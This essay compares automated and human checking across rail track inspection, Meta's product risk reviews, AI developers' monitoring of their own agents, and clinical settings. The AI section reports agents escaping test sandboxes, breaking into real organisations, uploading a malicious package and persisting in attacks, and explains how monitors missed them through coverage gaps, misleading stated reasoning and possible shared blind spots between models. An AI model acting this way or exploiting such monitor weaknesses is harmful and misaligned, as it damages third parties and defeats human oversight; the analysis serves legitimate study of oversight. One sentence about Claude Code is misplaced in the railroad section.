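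Congress asked the Federal Railroad Administration whether automation could detect every defect in the federal track standards. The agency responded with *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), which didn't appear to reach any definitive conclusions, according to Vantuono in *FRA to Congress*. A year later, the agency stated in the Federal Register (2024) that geometry measurement is not a substitute for visual inspection.

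The 26% figure is less clear, because BMWED describes the other 74% as a share of all track defects in one place and as a share of the defects that human inspectors find in another. The second description doesn't fit the union's own summary of the railroads' filings, in which about 98% of the defects that inspectors found were not geometry defects. The 26% may be a share of the defect types in the rulebook. Counting defects or defect types doesn't show how many derailments each type causes, which is what matters for the risk of rare severe failures.

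### From test programmes to a court order

The agency approved test programmes at the largest railroads in 2018. BNSF, one of the biggest railroads in the western United States, started with about 1,350 miles of track in Nebraska and Wyoming. Its plan, published in the Federal Register (2018), withdrew inspectors in steps, much as Utah later planned to withdraw its doctors. BNSF began with 6.95 "unprotected red tags" per 100 miles (roughly, track geometry faults that need action in places where trains have not already slowed down). It had to reduce that to 5.0 and then 4.8 before visual inspections on main lines could fall to two a month.

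In January 2021 the agency gave BNSF a five-year waiver from the normal inspection schedule and extended it to cover BNSF's route from Chicago to Los Angeles. But in 2022 it refused a similar waiver to Norfolk Southern and would not let BNSF add another 4,717 miles, mostly between Chicago and Seattle. The agency wanted to wait for an advisory committee of railroads, unions and others, which was trying to agree on national rules.

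BNSF sued the Federal Railroad Administration, and in March 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the agency's refusal. In *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Smith (2023) wrote that the agency had "barely articulated any basis at all" and gave it 100 days to decide again. The agency refused again that June, giving three reasons. The committee's working group gave up on reaching a consensus after 11 meetings, and the agency closed the task in March 2024.

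In June 2024 the court rejected all three reasons and ordered the agency to expand the waiver. It held that the agency could no longer wait for a committee that had failed. It also held that the agency was wrong to make BNSF show that the expansion would improve safety, because the law requires only that a waiver be in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety". Finally, the majority read the 2021 waiver as a promise to expand it if BNSF met certain conditions, and BNSF had met them.

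The court dismissed the list of faults that machines can't detect because the agency had considered the same list in 2021, granted the waiver anyway, and never explained why it had changed its mind. The court did not find that fewer visual inspections are safe. Judge Graves agreed that the refusal was badly reasoned but dissented from the order to expand the waiver. He noted that the agency could have raised safety problems that become apparent only over years, but hadn't.

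Railroads can run geometry cars as often as they like without a waiver, so the right comparison, as Judge Smith recognized, is between automated inspection with full visual inspection and automated inspection with less visual inspection. Most of the evidence the two sides cite doesn't compare these options.

### What the agency granted

The Association of American Railroads asked for a national waiver in April 2025. The agency granted a stricter version, which any railroad can use until December 2030.

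| | Railroads asked for | Agency granted |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections (normally twice a week) | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry runs | Monthly | Monthly |
| Time to act on a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to act on a serious geometry defect | 48 hours | Immediately |
| Return to normal visual inspections | After two months over a limit | The next inspection week |

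The limits are 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 serious ones per 100 miles tested. If a railroad exceeds either limit, it must return to the normal visual schedule until both rates are back within limits.

The deadlines start only after a qualified employee has reviewed the machine's data, so they are looser than they look. The agency requires prompt review but does not specify a number of hours. By contrast, a human inspector who finds a defect has to act at once, as twelve members of the U.S. Senate (2025) pointed out in a letter opposing the original request.

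Halving the number of inspections doubles the time that a fault which only people can find stays in the track. If inspectors come every $T$ days and each visit has a probability $p$ of finding the fault, it stays in the track for an average of

$$T\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

days. For a fault that inspectors notice half the time, the average is about 5 days with two inspections a week, 10 or 11 days with one, and 23 days with two a month. If such faults arise at a steady rate, twice as many will be in the track at any moment under the waiver, and more than four times as many would have been under the railroads' proposal.

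The change matters most for faults that become dangerous over several days or a few weeks, so it won't necessarily double the number of derailments. A washout can become deadly within hours, so neither schedule protects much against it, and a slowly rotting crosstie will probably be found in time under both. Nobody has published how many derailments the faults in between cause.

### Where 4.54 against 0.01 comes from

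The most widely quoted evidence for automated inspection is that it finds 4.54 defects per 100 miles, while manual inspection finds only 0.01. Judge Smith's 2023 opinion attributes both numbers to "observation by BNSF". The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reports that they come from two years of testing that compared manual inspection alone with a test area that had both the technology and reduced visual inspections.

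BNSF's argument was about geometry defects, and its figures can't cover every kind of defect. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) summarises April 2026 data from CSX, a large railroad in the eastern states that had not yet joined the waiver. Visual inspectors found 252 defects in 56,989 miles, or 0.44 per 100 miles. That is 44 times the rate in BNSF's comparison, although none of the 252 were geometry defects. Machines found 60 geometry defects in 26,730 miles, or 0.22 per 100 miles.

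Measuring faults found per mile also makes frequent inspection look less effective. Inspectors who cover a line twice a week travel about nine times as many miles as a machine that covers it once a month. If both found the same number of faults, the inspectors' rate per mile would be about a ninth of the machine's. The difference in mileage could explain only a small part of BNSF's 454-fold gap, so inspectors clearly miss most small geometry faults.

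Other comparisons give very different ratios. The industry association cites a test in which machines found 200 times as many defects as people did. *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, from the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the technology, reports more than 10 times as many in some pilots. BMWED reports that people find many times more defects than machines do. Much of the disagreement disappears if geometry defects are counted separately. The first two rows below come from the union's summary of the filings that railroads made before joining the waiver.

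| | Inspectors: all defects | Inspectors: geometry defects | Machines: geometry defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX (April 2026) | 252 | 0 | 60 |

At all three railroads, the machines found more geometry defects than the inspectors did, while the inspectors found nearly all the other defects. BMWED opposes the waiver and compiled these counts itself, but they are more believable because they include a geometry result that is unfavorable to its members.

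At BNSF, however, inspectors found at least 42 of the serious geometry defects and machines found only 10, probably because inspectors pass more often. Serious faults are easier for a person to notice. An inspector who notices such a fault half the time will find it after about 5 days on average, or 10 to 11 days with only one visual inspection a week. A monthly machine run would take about 15 days on average even if it never missed anything. The machine can therefore have a much lower miss rate per run and still be slower to find the worst faults. These defect counts come from one railroad's filing, so they don't establish a general pattern, but they show why the total number of geometry defects is a poor guide to the risk of rare severe failures.

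Some of the faults the machines flag may be false alarms. At CSX, inspectors sent to check flagged faults couldn't confirm a third of them. Some of those may still have been real, since a gap that opens under a loaded train can close before an inspector arrives to measure it.

There is little evidence on derailments. The Federal Railroad Administration (2021) told Congress that no derailments related to track geometry had occurred on any of the test territories. That is encouraging, but the programmes had added inspections only for geometry. Any harm from removing visual inspections would appear in derailments with other causes, which that statement doesn't cover.

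Norfolk Southern (2025) cited more relevant evidence, a fall in visual defects as its own test progressed. This is good evidence for the railroad's case if the track was in better condition. But inspectors may also find fewer defects because they look less often, and several railroads in the tests never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum. The fall would be convincing only if someone had checked how many visible defects remained after the inspectors had passed.

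### What the reversion trigger leaves out

The strengths of the waiver's trigger are that it is numerical, takes effect within days, and requires no proof that the track has become unsafe. TTD, a federation of transport unions that opposes any cut in visual inspection, argues that any waiver granted should follow the national one, because its triggers are stronger than those in BNSF's separate waiver.

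But the trigger counts only defects that geometry systems can detect. Suppose halving visual inspections leaves twice as many cracked joint bars in the track. Both figures could stay well within their limits, so the railroad would keep inspecting once a week. The first clear sign of the problem might be a derailment. Railroads must report every derailment on waiver track within 24 hours and analyse the cause of those due to the track. The agency can then choose to pause the waiver over track-caused derailments, but no number of derailments automatically restores the second weekly inspection.

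Track geometry gives some warning of other problems. Rotten crossties eventually let the rails spread, and poor drainage lets the track sink, so a neglected line usually has more geometry defects. The agency relies on this reasoning when it treats a breach as a sign that a railroad isn't maintaining its track properly. The reasoning holds for gradual, general neglect but not for a broken switch part or an obstruction on the line.

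The remedy is also a poor fit for the problem. The trigger requires the railroad to add visual inspections when geometry gets worse, but these find few geometry defects. It doesn't require them when crossties or joints get worse, even though they would help a great deal there. In practice the trigger is largely a financial penalty for poor geometry.

If a faulty sensor on a geometry car stopped detecting wide gauge, the measured defect rate would fall and the railroad could go on inspecting less. The trigger in Claude Code's auto mode has the same weakness. Railroads must verify every automated find in the field, but this exposes only false alarms. To find missed defects, someone has to measure the same track independently, and the agency says it may run its own geometry cars over waiver lines and compare the results. It also bans railroads from imposing a speed limit just before a test so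 that faults no longer count as defects, then lifting it without making repairs.

The amount of track a railroad averages together also matters. CSX put all 40 of its subdivisions, about 4,516 miles of track, into one reporting group. A single 100-mile stretch could have 40 geometry defects, twenty times the limit, and the group would still pass at 1.9 per 100 miles if the other lines averaged 1.0. Union Pacific instead divided about 2,198 miles into 10 groups. In a group of 220 miles tested once, a single serious defect gives a rate of 0.45 per 100 miles, more than four times the limit for serious defects. A group needs at least 1,000 miles of testing to pass with one serious defect. Small groups send inspectors back after a single serious defect, but that is probably a better error than letting a large group's average hide a bad line.

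The limits are also loose for some railroads. CSX's April rate of 0.22 geometry defects per 100 miles could grow almost ninefold before it triggered the limit. A limit based on each railroad's own starting rate would detect worsening track much sooner.

The agency could add a second trigger with little new data, because railroads must already report the type and location of every defect their inspectors find. The raw count would be misleading, since it can fall when people look less often. A better measure would be the number of defects that independent inspectors still find on a random sample of track just after a routine inspection. The agency reserves the right to pause a waiver if its inspectors' reports differ significantly from the railroad's, but it has set no numerical threshold.

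A reversion trigger also requires enough trained people to do the restored inspections. If BNSF exceeded a limit in one of its two reporting territories, it would have to resume twice-weekly inspections across thousands of miles the following week, which would be hard if it had already cut the inspectors' jobs.

### The first months of the waiver

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF began using it in its southern territory on 5 April. CSX was due to follow on 1 July and BNSF's northern territory on 5 July. The waiver would then cover nearly a third of the track of the largest American railroads, according to the union BMWED. The union says it has confirmed that Union Pacific and BNSF cut visual inspections to once a week where their waivers had begun.

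Railroads must report monthly, and the agency has said it will publish the reports. According to BMWED's summary of the first month, inspectors found 2,560 defects in BNSF's southern territory and machines found 157. For Union Pacific, the figures were about 610 and 90. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) gives combined totals of about 3,573 and 454, which don't match the sums of those figures. By either count, inspectors found far more defects than machines did, as expected, since inspectors look for many more kinds. The union also points to defects that inspectors found after a machine had passed, but this proves little unless they were geometry defects that already existed then.

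In the first reports, three Union Pacific routes exceeded the limit for serious defects, which under the waiver should have returned them to two visual inspections a week. BNSF had more than 1,000 miles of track that the machines had not tested, and Union Pacific had more than 100. The union says that BNSF, the largest participant, included no derailment data in its report, although the waiver requires a list of all derailments every month. The report therefore lacked the main information that could reveal a rise in derailments from causes other than track geometry.

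Union Pacific reported three derailments on its waiver lines in just over a month. That is too few to show a change, because three derailments are consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 in a period that long. Some may also have had nothing to do with the track, since railroads have to report those derailments too.

Trains have derailed four times in 2026 near Altoona, Pennsylvania, on a Norfolk Southern line that joined the waiver on 2 August. Two of the derailments, on 11 August and 23 October, happened after the line joined. But the railroad told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). If so, the waiver can't have caused those derailments. For the same reason, a good record on that line would not show that fewer inspections are safe, and the agency wrote in its letter that it won't accept such data as evidence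 for cutting them.

The agency plans to use the first year's results to decide whether railroads can cut visual inspections further. Opponents in Congress want to end the cuts. The bipartisan Secure Tracks Act would write the twice-weekly schedule into law and keep automated inspection as a supplement. An amendment by Titus would go further and forbid any waiver unless the alternative method detects every condition that federal rules recognise as unsafe. No single method could pass that test, including visual inspection, which misses most small geometry defects.

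## Companies that review their own products with AI

Companies that use AI to check their own software mostly decide for themselves what to measure and publish, whereas American railroads that cut back visual inspections have to report defects to a regulator every month. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses AI to assess the risks of new features before launch. AI developers use models to grade safety tests, read records of what other models did, and monitor systems in use.

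### Meta's risk reviews

For years, Meta's reviewers assessed whether new features could violate users' privacy, harm minors, or spread misleading or toxic content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, May 2025) describes internal documents with a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews.

Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them, and the team itself verifies before launch that it has met those requirements. People no longer review projects by default, but they still review some, such as those that involve new risks or those where the team asks for more feedback. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could reach users. According to EMARKETER, the news site The Information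 reported in February 2025 that Meta's privacy teams might also lose their say in whether to delay launches.

Since 2012, an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has governed how Meta handles personal information. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that this agreement requires the company to review products for privacy. The agency's control over reviews for violent content or falsehoods is less obvious. In the European Union, which has stricter rules for online platforms, decisions about products and user data were to stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

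Meta said in its defence that it automates only low-risk decisions, keeps human experts for "novel and complex issues", and audits the AI's decisions on projects that no human reviewed. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and the spread of violent or false content. Both accounts can be true, since many changes in a sensitive area are trivial. Protection against severe harm then depends on correctly separating low-risk changes from novel ones, because a dangerous change that looks routine never reaches an expert.

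Former staff doubted that product teams could do this sorting well. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. If a team hasn't thought of how people might misuse its feature, it won't report that risk in the questionnaire, just as a patient in Utah's prescription pilot may forget to mention failing kidneys. A former executive also raised the exposure problem, saying that launching more products with less scrutiny creates more risk.

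Another former employee thought that faster reviews were self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds problems that the company should have taken more seriously. People reviewed most of those launches, so human review missed serious problems too.

Meta's chief privacy officer for products described the new system in March 2026 in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). He writes that the AI fills in documents, finds the applicable legal requirements, and scans proposals for potential issues and coding gaps during development. That would make the review depend less on the team's own answers. He says that in most cases the AI does a first pass and experts double-check it for accuracy. But he wants manual work to be "the fallback", and he doesn't say what share of decisions experts recheck.

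Companies could probably have people recheck many of their AI reviews. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and its *Privacy Progress Update* reports that more than 3,000 people work mainly on privacy. At 30,000 reviews a year, that would be about ten per person. Most of those people have other duties, but Meta could still have a person check every review.

Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" without giving an error rate for either the AI or the people it replaced. Meta doesn't seem to have published any figures on severe harms that the AI or the human reviewers missed. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, an article for the privacy group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI is unsuited to the task. Without figures, neither side can show whether severe misses have become rarer or more common.

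Meta's audits may not settle the question either. Suppose the AI decides 27,000 reviews a year, one in 1,000 of them hides a severe problem, and the AI misses 20% of those. It would let through about five severe problems a year, and an audit of a random 5% of its decisions would include one only about once every four years. Audits that concentrate on sensitive changes, such as those to teenagers' accounts, would do better, as would comparing the AI's decisions with those made by staff in Europe. If staff in Ireland stop a change that the AI has cleared for other countries, the AI has probably missed a problem.

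### How AI developers use models as reviewers

AI developers automate far more checking than Meta does, and have published more about how well it works. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described how it monitors its staff's use of AI agents. For most staff, one monitor, based on the older model Claude Opus 4.6, read everything agents wrote in the most common internal tools, including their reasoning. It read only 5% of the output from other tool-using agents. A second monitor, which also read the prompts, covered everything the first monitor flagged, a quarter of the steps in which agents in the common tools took actions, and 0.2% of most other agent traffic.

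Another automated stage then discarded 95% of the second monitor's flags and summarised the most worrying cases. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week, which are full records of what an agent read, wrote and did.

Anthropic also used Claude models to grade safety tests and to watch for bad behaviour during training. To check these graders, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that didn't depend on the graders' scores. They did not find "many important false negatives", which suggests they found a few.

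Anthropic tested the monitors on several kinds of material.

| Material | Monitor | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic samples of misaligned reasoning | First | 72% |
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour | Second | 100% |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless actions or security risks | Second | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary internal traffic | First | 1.2% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | Second | 1% |

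The second monitor did worse on real incidents than on invented ones, but there were only seven real incidents. It missed two of the seven, which is consistent with a miss rate anywhere from 8% to 64% (95% Wilson interval).

The filters that follow the monitors cause further misses. Anthropic planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and four of them reached the researchers. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitors flagged both, but the filters didn't pass either to a researcher, probably because Anthropic had built them to focus on the most serious risks. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring how many real problems the new version discards.

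The pipeline found several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took, and cases of dishonesty that nothing else had caught. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings from automated monitors about flawed training environments (the tasks on which a model practises), so those environments stayed in use for longer. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments in production.

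### What noticed the 2026 incidents

The risk update also reported that Anthropic's monitoring of staff use did not cover most evaluations, the tests developers run to find out what a model can do. Several of the year's most serious known incidents happened during evaluations.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI wasn't yet running its current monitor, which reads models' written reasoning. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

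OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests, which were break-in exercises against fictional targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

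Anthropic didn't notice the earliest of these break-ins, from April, for about three months. Irregular, the company that built the tests, hadn't noticed the open connection, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. The only check known to have worked at the time was the automated security at PyPI, a public library of Python software. It removed a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded, but this took about an hour, and 15 systems had installed the package by then.

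Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests. Sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. A random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. When Anthropic searched the whole set, it found all three incidents within a day. No team of people could have done that search by reading.

That search was also incomplete. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

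This result is less reassuring than the figure of 481 million makes it seem. In the only known test of whether the scan can recognise such incidents, it found the four Anthropic already knew about. With only four cases, the miss rate could still be as high as 53%, as in the triage test with four medical conditions.

The office of U.S. Representative Casar argued in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi asked how Anthropic could be sure that its monitoring would reveal a badly misbehaving model, as the company had argued, when it had noticed nothing until OpenAI's disclosure.

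These failures were mostly failures of coverage, and a monitor's miss rate doesn't include cases that it never reads. If a monitor reads a share $c$ of the dangerous actions and misses a share $m$ of those it reads, the overall miss rate is

$$1 - c\,(1-m).$$

A monitor that misses 10% of the dangerous actions it checks will miss 55% of all dangerous actions if it checks only half of them, and 100% if someone forgot to switch it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a case of the last kind. The filters that stop Claude from helping people build biological weapons did not run on those chats from May 2025 until April 2026, so better filters would have made no difference.

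Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of agents. In cybersecurity tests, a new classifier checks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, but it built them with those incidents in mind, so this is weak evidence of how they would handle a different kind of failure.

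### Whether existing monitors would have caught them

Anthropic also ran the transcripts of the first three incidents through monitors it had built for other purposes. These included the auto mode classifier from Claude Code and the first stage of Anthropic's offline monitoring, which reads transcripts afterwards and was by then based on the newer Claude Opus 4.8.

| Model under test | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Actions that the offline monitor would have flagged |
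|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% |
| Internal research model | 7% | Some, but only because of what the model wrote about the harm |

The 1% for Mythos 5 roughly matches the rate at which the April version had flagged ordinary internal traffic, so the most worrying of the three incidents would have looked like normal work. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor judged its actions by that description. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

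Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not have worked for the research model. That model eventually identified its target as real, wrote that it had caused harm, and stopped. Without those remarks, the monitor flagged nothing. To catch both kinds of case, a developer would have to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, which costs more and produces more false alarms.

The filters on Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three attacks. But the instructions for the exercise also trigger those filters, so they would have stopped the legitimate tests too. Developers therefore switch them off for this work, which leaves the models' riskiest tests without the protection that ordinary users get.

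People made the same mistake as the offline monitor. In July Anthropic said publicly that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that claim, at least as a full explanation, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs. By then its researchers had changed the evidence in the transcripts and rerun the models from the edited points. Mythos 5 usually continued the attack even when the signs of a real target were clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous.

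### Why the trade-off is hardest here

In breast screening, the number of cancers in the population limits how many a faulty AI can miss. There is no agreed upper limit on the harm that AI systems could do if they escaped their developers' control. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* considers how misaligned models could cause catastrophic harm, including by sabotaging safety research, copying themselves out of the company, and interfering with decisions inside governments. Anthropic rated the risk as "low", up from "very low" in February. These labels aren't numbers, so they can't be used to calculate expected loss.

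Suppose a cheaper check saves $A$ a year and raises the yearly probability of a catastrophe by $\delta$. On average, it is worth having only if the catastrophe would cost less than $A/\delta$. If the check saves $100 million a year, the break-even loss is $10 trillion when the probability rises by one in 100,000 and $100 billion when it rises by one in 1,000. To use this rule, a developer would have to know the size of the worst loss and a very small change in its probability.

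The incidents don't provide that probability. Anthropic reports that the offline monitor would have caught two of the three incidents it examined. One miss in three is consistent with a miss rate anywhere from 6% to 79%. None of the incidents was close to a catastrophe, and a monitor that detects a reckless break-in might do better or worse on patient sabotage. There are no known real cases of such sabotage.

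Even if a person could read each of the 481 million transcripts in ten minutes, reading them all would occupy about 47,000 people for a year, so for most of this material the AI check has replaced no check at all. (The break-ins each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work.) The realistic alternative to automated monitoring is to run far fewer agents, and a fair comparison would weigh the benefits of monitoring against the risk from the extra agent activity that companies accept because of it.

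In April Anthropic argued that imperfect monitoring might still be enough, because a misaligned model would probably attempt something dangerous more than once, giving the monitors more than one chance to catch it. If the model has $n$ good opportunities and takes each one independently with probability $p$, the chance of exactly one attempt is $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. This is highest when $p = 1/n$, and that maximum falls towards $1/e$, or about 37%, as $n$ grows. So with many opportunities, there is at least about a 63% chance that the model makes either no attempts or more than one. If a monitor misses each attempt independently with probability 10%, it misses both of two attempts only 1% of the time.

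The argument is reasonable for harm that the company can reverse, and Anthropic limits its conclusion to threats from which it could recover. The argument fails if the first attempt does permanent damage. It also requires the monitor's misses to be independent. If the monitor overlooks a whole kind of action, or accepts the same false explanation every time, it will miss the second attempt whenever it misses the first, and the chance of missing both stays at 10%.

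Misses are more likely to repeat in this way when the reviewer and the model under review come from the same developer. Claude models grade Claude's tests and monitor Claude's work, and the August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Anthropic considered whether its models might cover for each other and thought it unlikely. It set up scenarios that might lead a monitoring model to overlook another copy's bad behaviour and saw nothing concerning, but the scenarios were few and not very realistic, and another Claude model did most of the grading.

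Models with similar training can make the same mistake without cooperating, because they may find the same bad argument convincing. The offline monitor and Mythos 5 did. Anthropic's staff initially accepted much the same argument, so shared training can't be the whole explanation in that case. A reviewer from another company might have different weaknesses, and experiments on shared errors have tested this.

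### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Most of these monitors depend on what a model writes and does, and that evidence may be getting weaker. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors that read transcripts will miss more.

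Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies the internal activity of models, and has shifted its work towards safety tools that could be useful within about 18 months. Some of these tools translate the activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. But on 3 December 2026 the team judged that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. When Anthropic used such methods on the Mythos 5 transcript, they gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. The British government's AI Security Institute had reached a similar view of the whole field the day before the team's announcement. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

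Outsiders may soon be able to measure more of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how well the company oversees its agents. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators about the same access as its own risk assessment teams so they can verify safety practices and report incidents. Those evaluators could plant severe cases that neither the staff nor the monitoring models have seen, and publish how many got past each stage.

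## Keeping a person alongside the AI

Organisations that worry about what an AI check will miss usually keep a person in the process. For example, a nurse sees the AI's prediction next to the patient's chart, or an official confirms the AI's decision before it takes effect. This prevents severe failures only if the person catches the AI's errors. How well the person performs alone is a poor guide to whether they will catch them, because the AI's answer can change their judgement.

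### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, measured this effect in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses took part. Each participant judged ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. The screen always showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, it also showed an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

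Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale that ran up to 10. Good judgement meant high concern for patients who turned out to be emergencies and low concern for the rest. The researchers expressed the AI's effect as a percentage of the gap between the two groups' average ratings when participants worked without AI. Suppose emergencies averaged 7 and other patients averaged 4, a gap of 3 points. A misleading prediction that lowered concern for an emergency by 3 points would then count as 100% worse, and the patient would get no more attention than someone in no danger.

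*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The algorithm struggled with some cases that unaided participants found easy, so each should have compensated for the other's mistakes. Instead, participants followed the misleading predictions, mistaking emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

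The annotations didn't help much, even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. Rayo told Ohio State News that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Follow-up analyses suggested that participants couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and the researchers don't think laziness explains the results.

An average over cases would almost completely hide the harm from misleading predictions. If every prediction made nurses either 60% better or 108% worse, the midpoints for the best and worst predictions, and 5% of predictions misled them, the average effect would be 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 108, or about 52% better. The average would stay positive until about 36% of predictions were misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average would see a large improvement, although the AI had cancelled out the nurse's judgement for one patient in twenty.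 The average also gives needless worry about a stable patient the same weight as a failure to worry about a dying one.

The researchers chose cases to cover good, mediocre and poor predictions, so the experiment can't show how often AI predictions would mislead nurses on a real ward. With only ten cases, the worst figures may depend on very few of them. Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience protects against bad predictions, and participants rated their concern without having to treat anyone or being able to ask a colleague. The comparison is with nurses working alone, so it supports the claim that adding an AI can make severe misses more likely, but not the claim that a hospital would do better to remove the nurse and let the AI decide.

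### Losing the skill

People may also get worse at a task if an AI helps them with it for long enough. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared the colonoscopies these doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

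Sánchez reports that the share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjusting for other differences. But nobody randomised the patients, and the comparison covered only three months on either side, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could still explain it.

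A later study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of patients before using the AI, 31.5% while using it and 30.0% afterwards. For the six experienced doctors, the odds of finding one after using the AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The adjusted Polish estimate, 0.69, lies outside that interval, though the two studies counted different things.

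Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI. If so, the danger is greater when the AI fails for an afternoon than when an organisation goes back to human checking for good. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI enough to lose any skill, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

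Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection didn't decline after AI was introduced. But doctors can improve with practice over three years, which could mask a loss of skill caused by AI. On present evidence, skill loss is a plausible risk that one observational study supports and two others don't.

### Paying people to stay alert

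Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, have modelled a different problem, which is that when an AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything will nearly always be right too. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, they conclude that an organisation has to pay more to keep reviewers vigilant as the AI becomes more reliable.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a general version of the model. The AI's output is wrong with probability $p$. A reviewer chooses how much effort $e$ to make, between 0 and 1, and catches a wrong output with probability $q(e)$. Effort has a personal cost $c(e)$, which rises more and more steeply. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays an amount $R$ for each output that turns out to be correct. The reviewer knows all this and chooses the effort that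 maximises

$$R\,[1-p\,(1-q(e))]-c(e).$$

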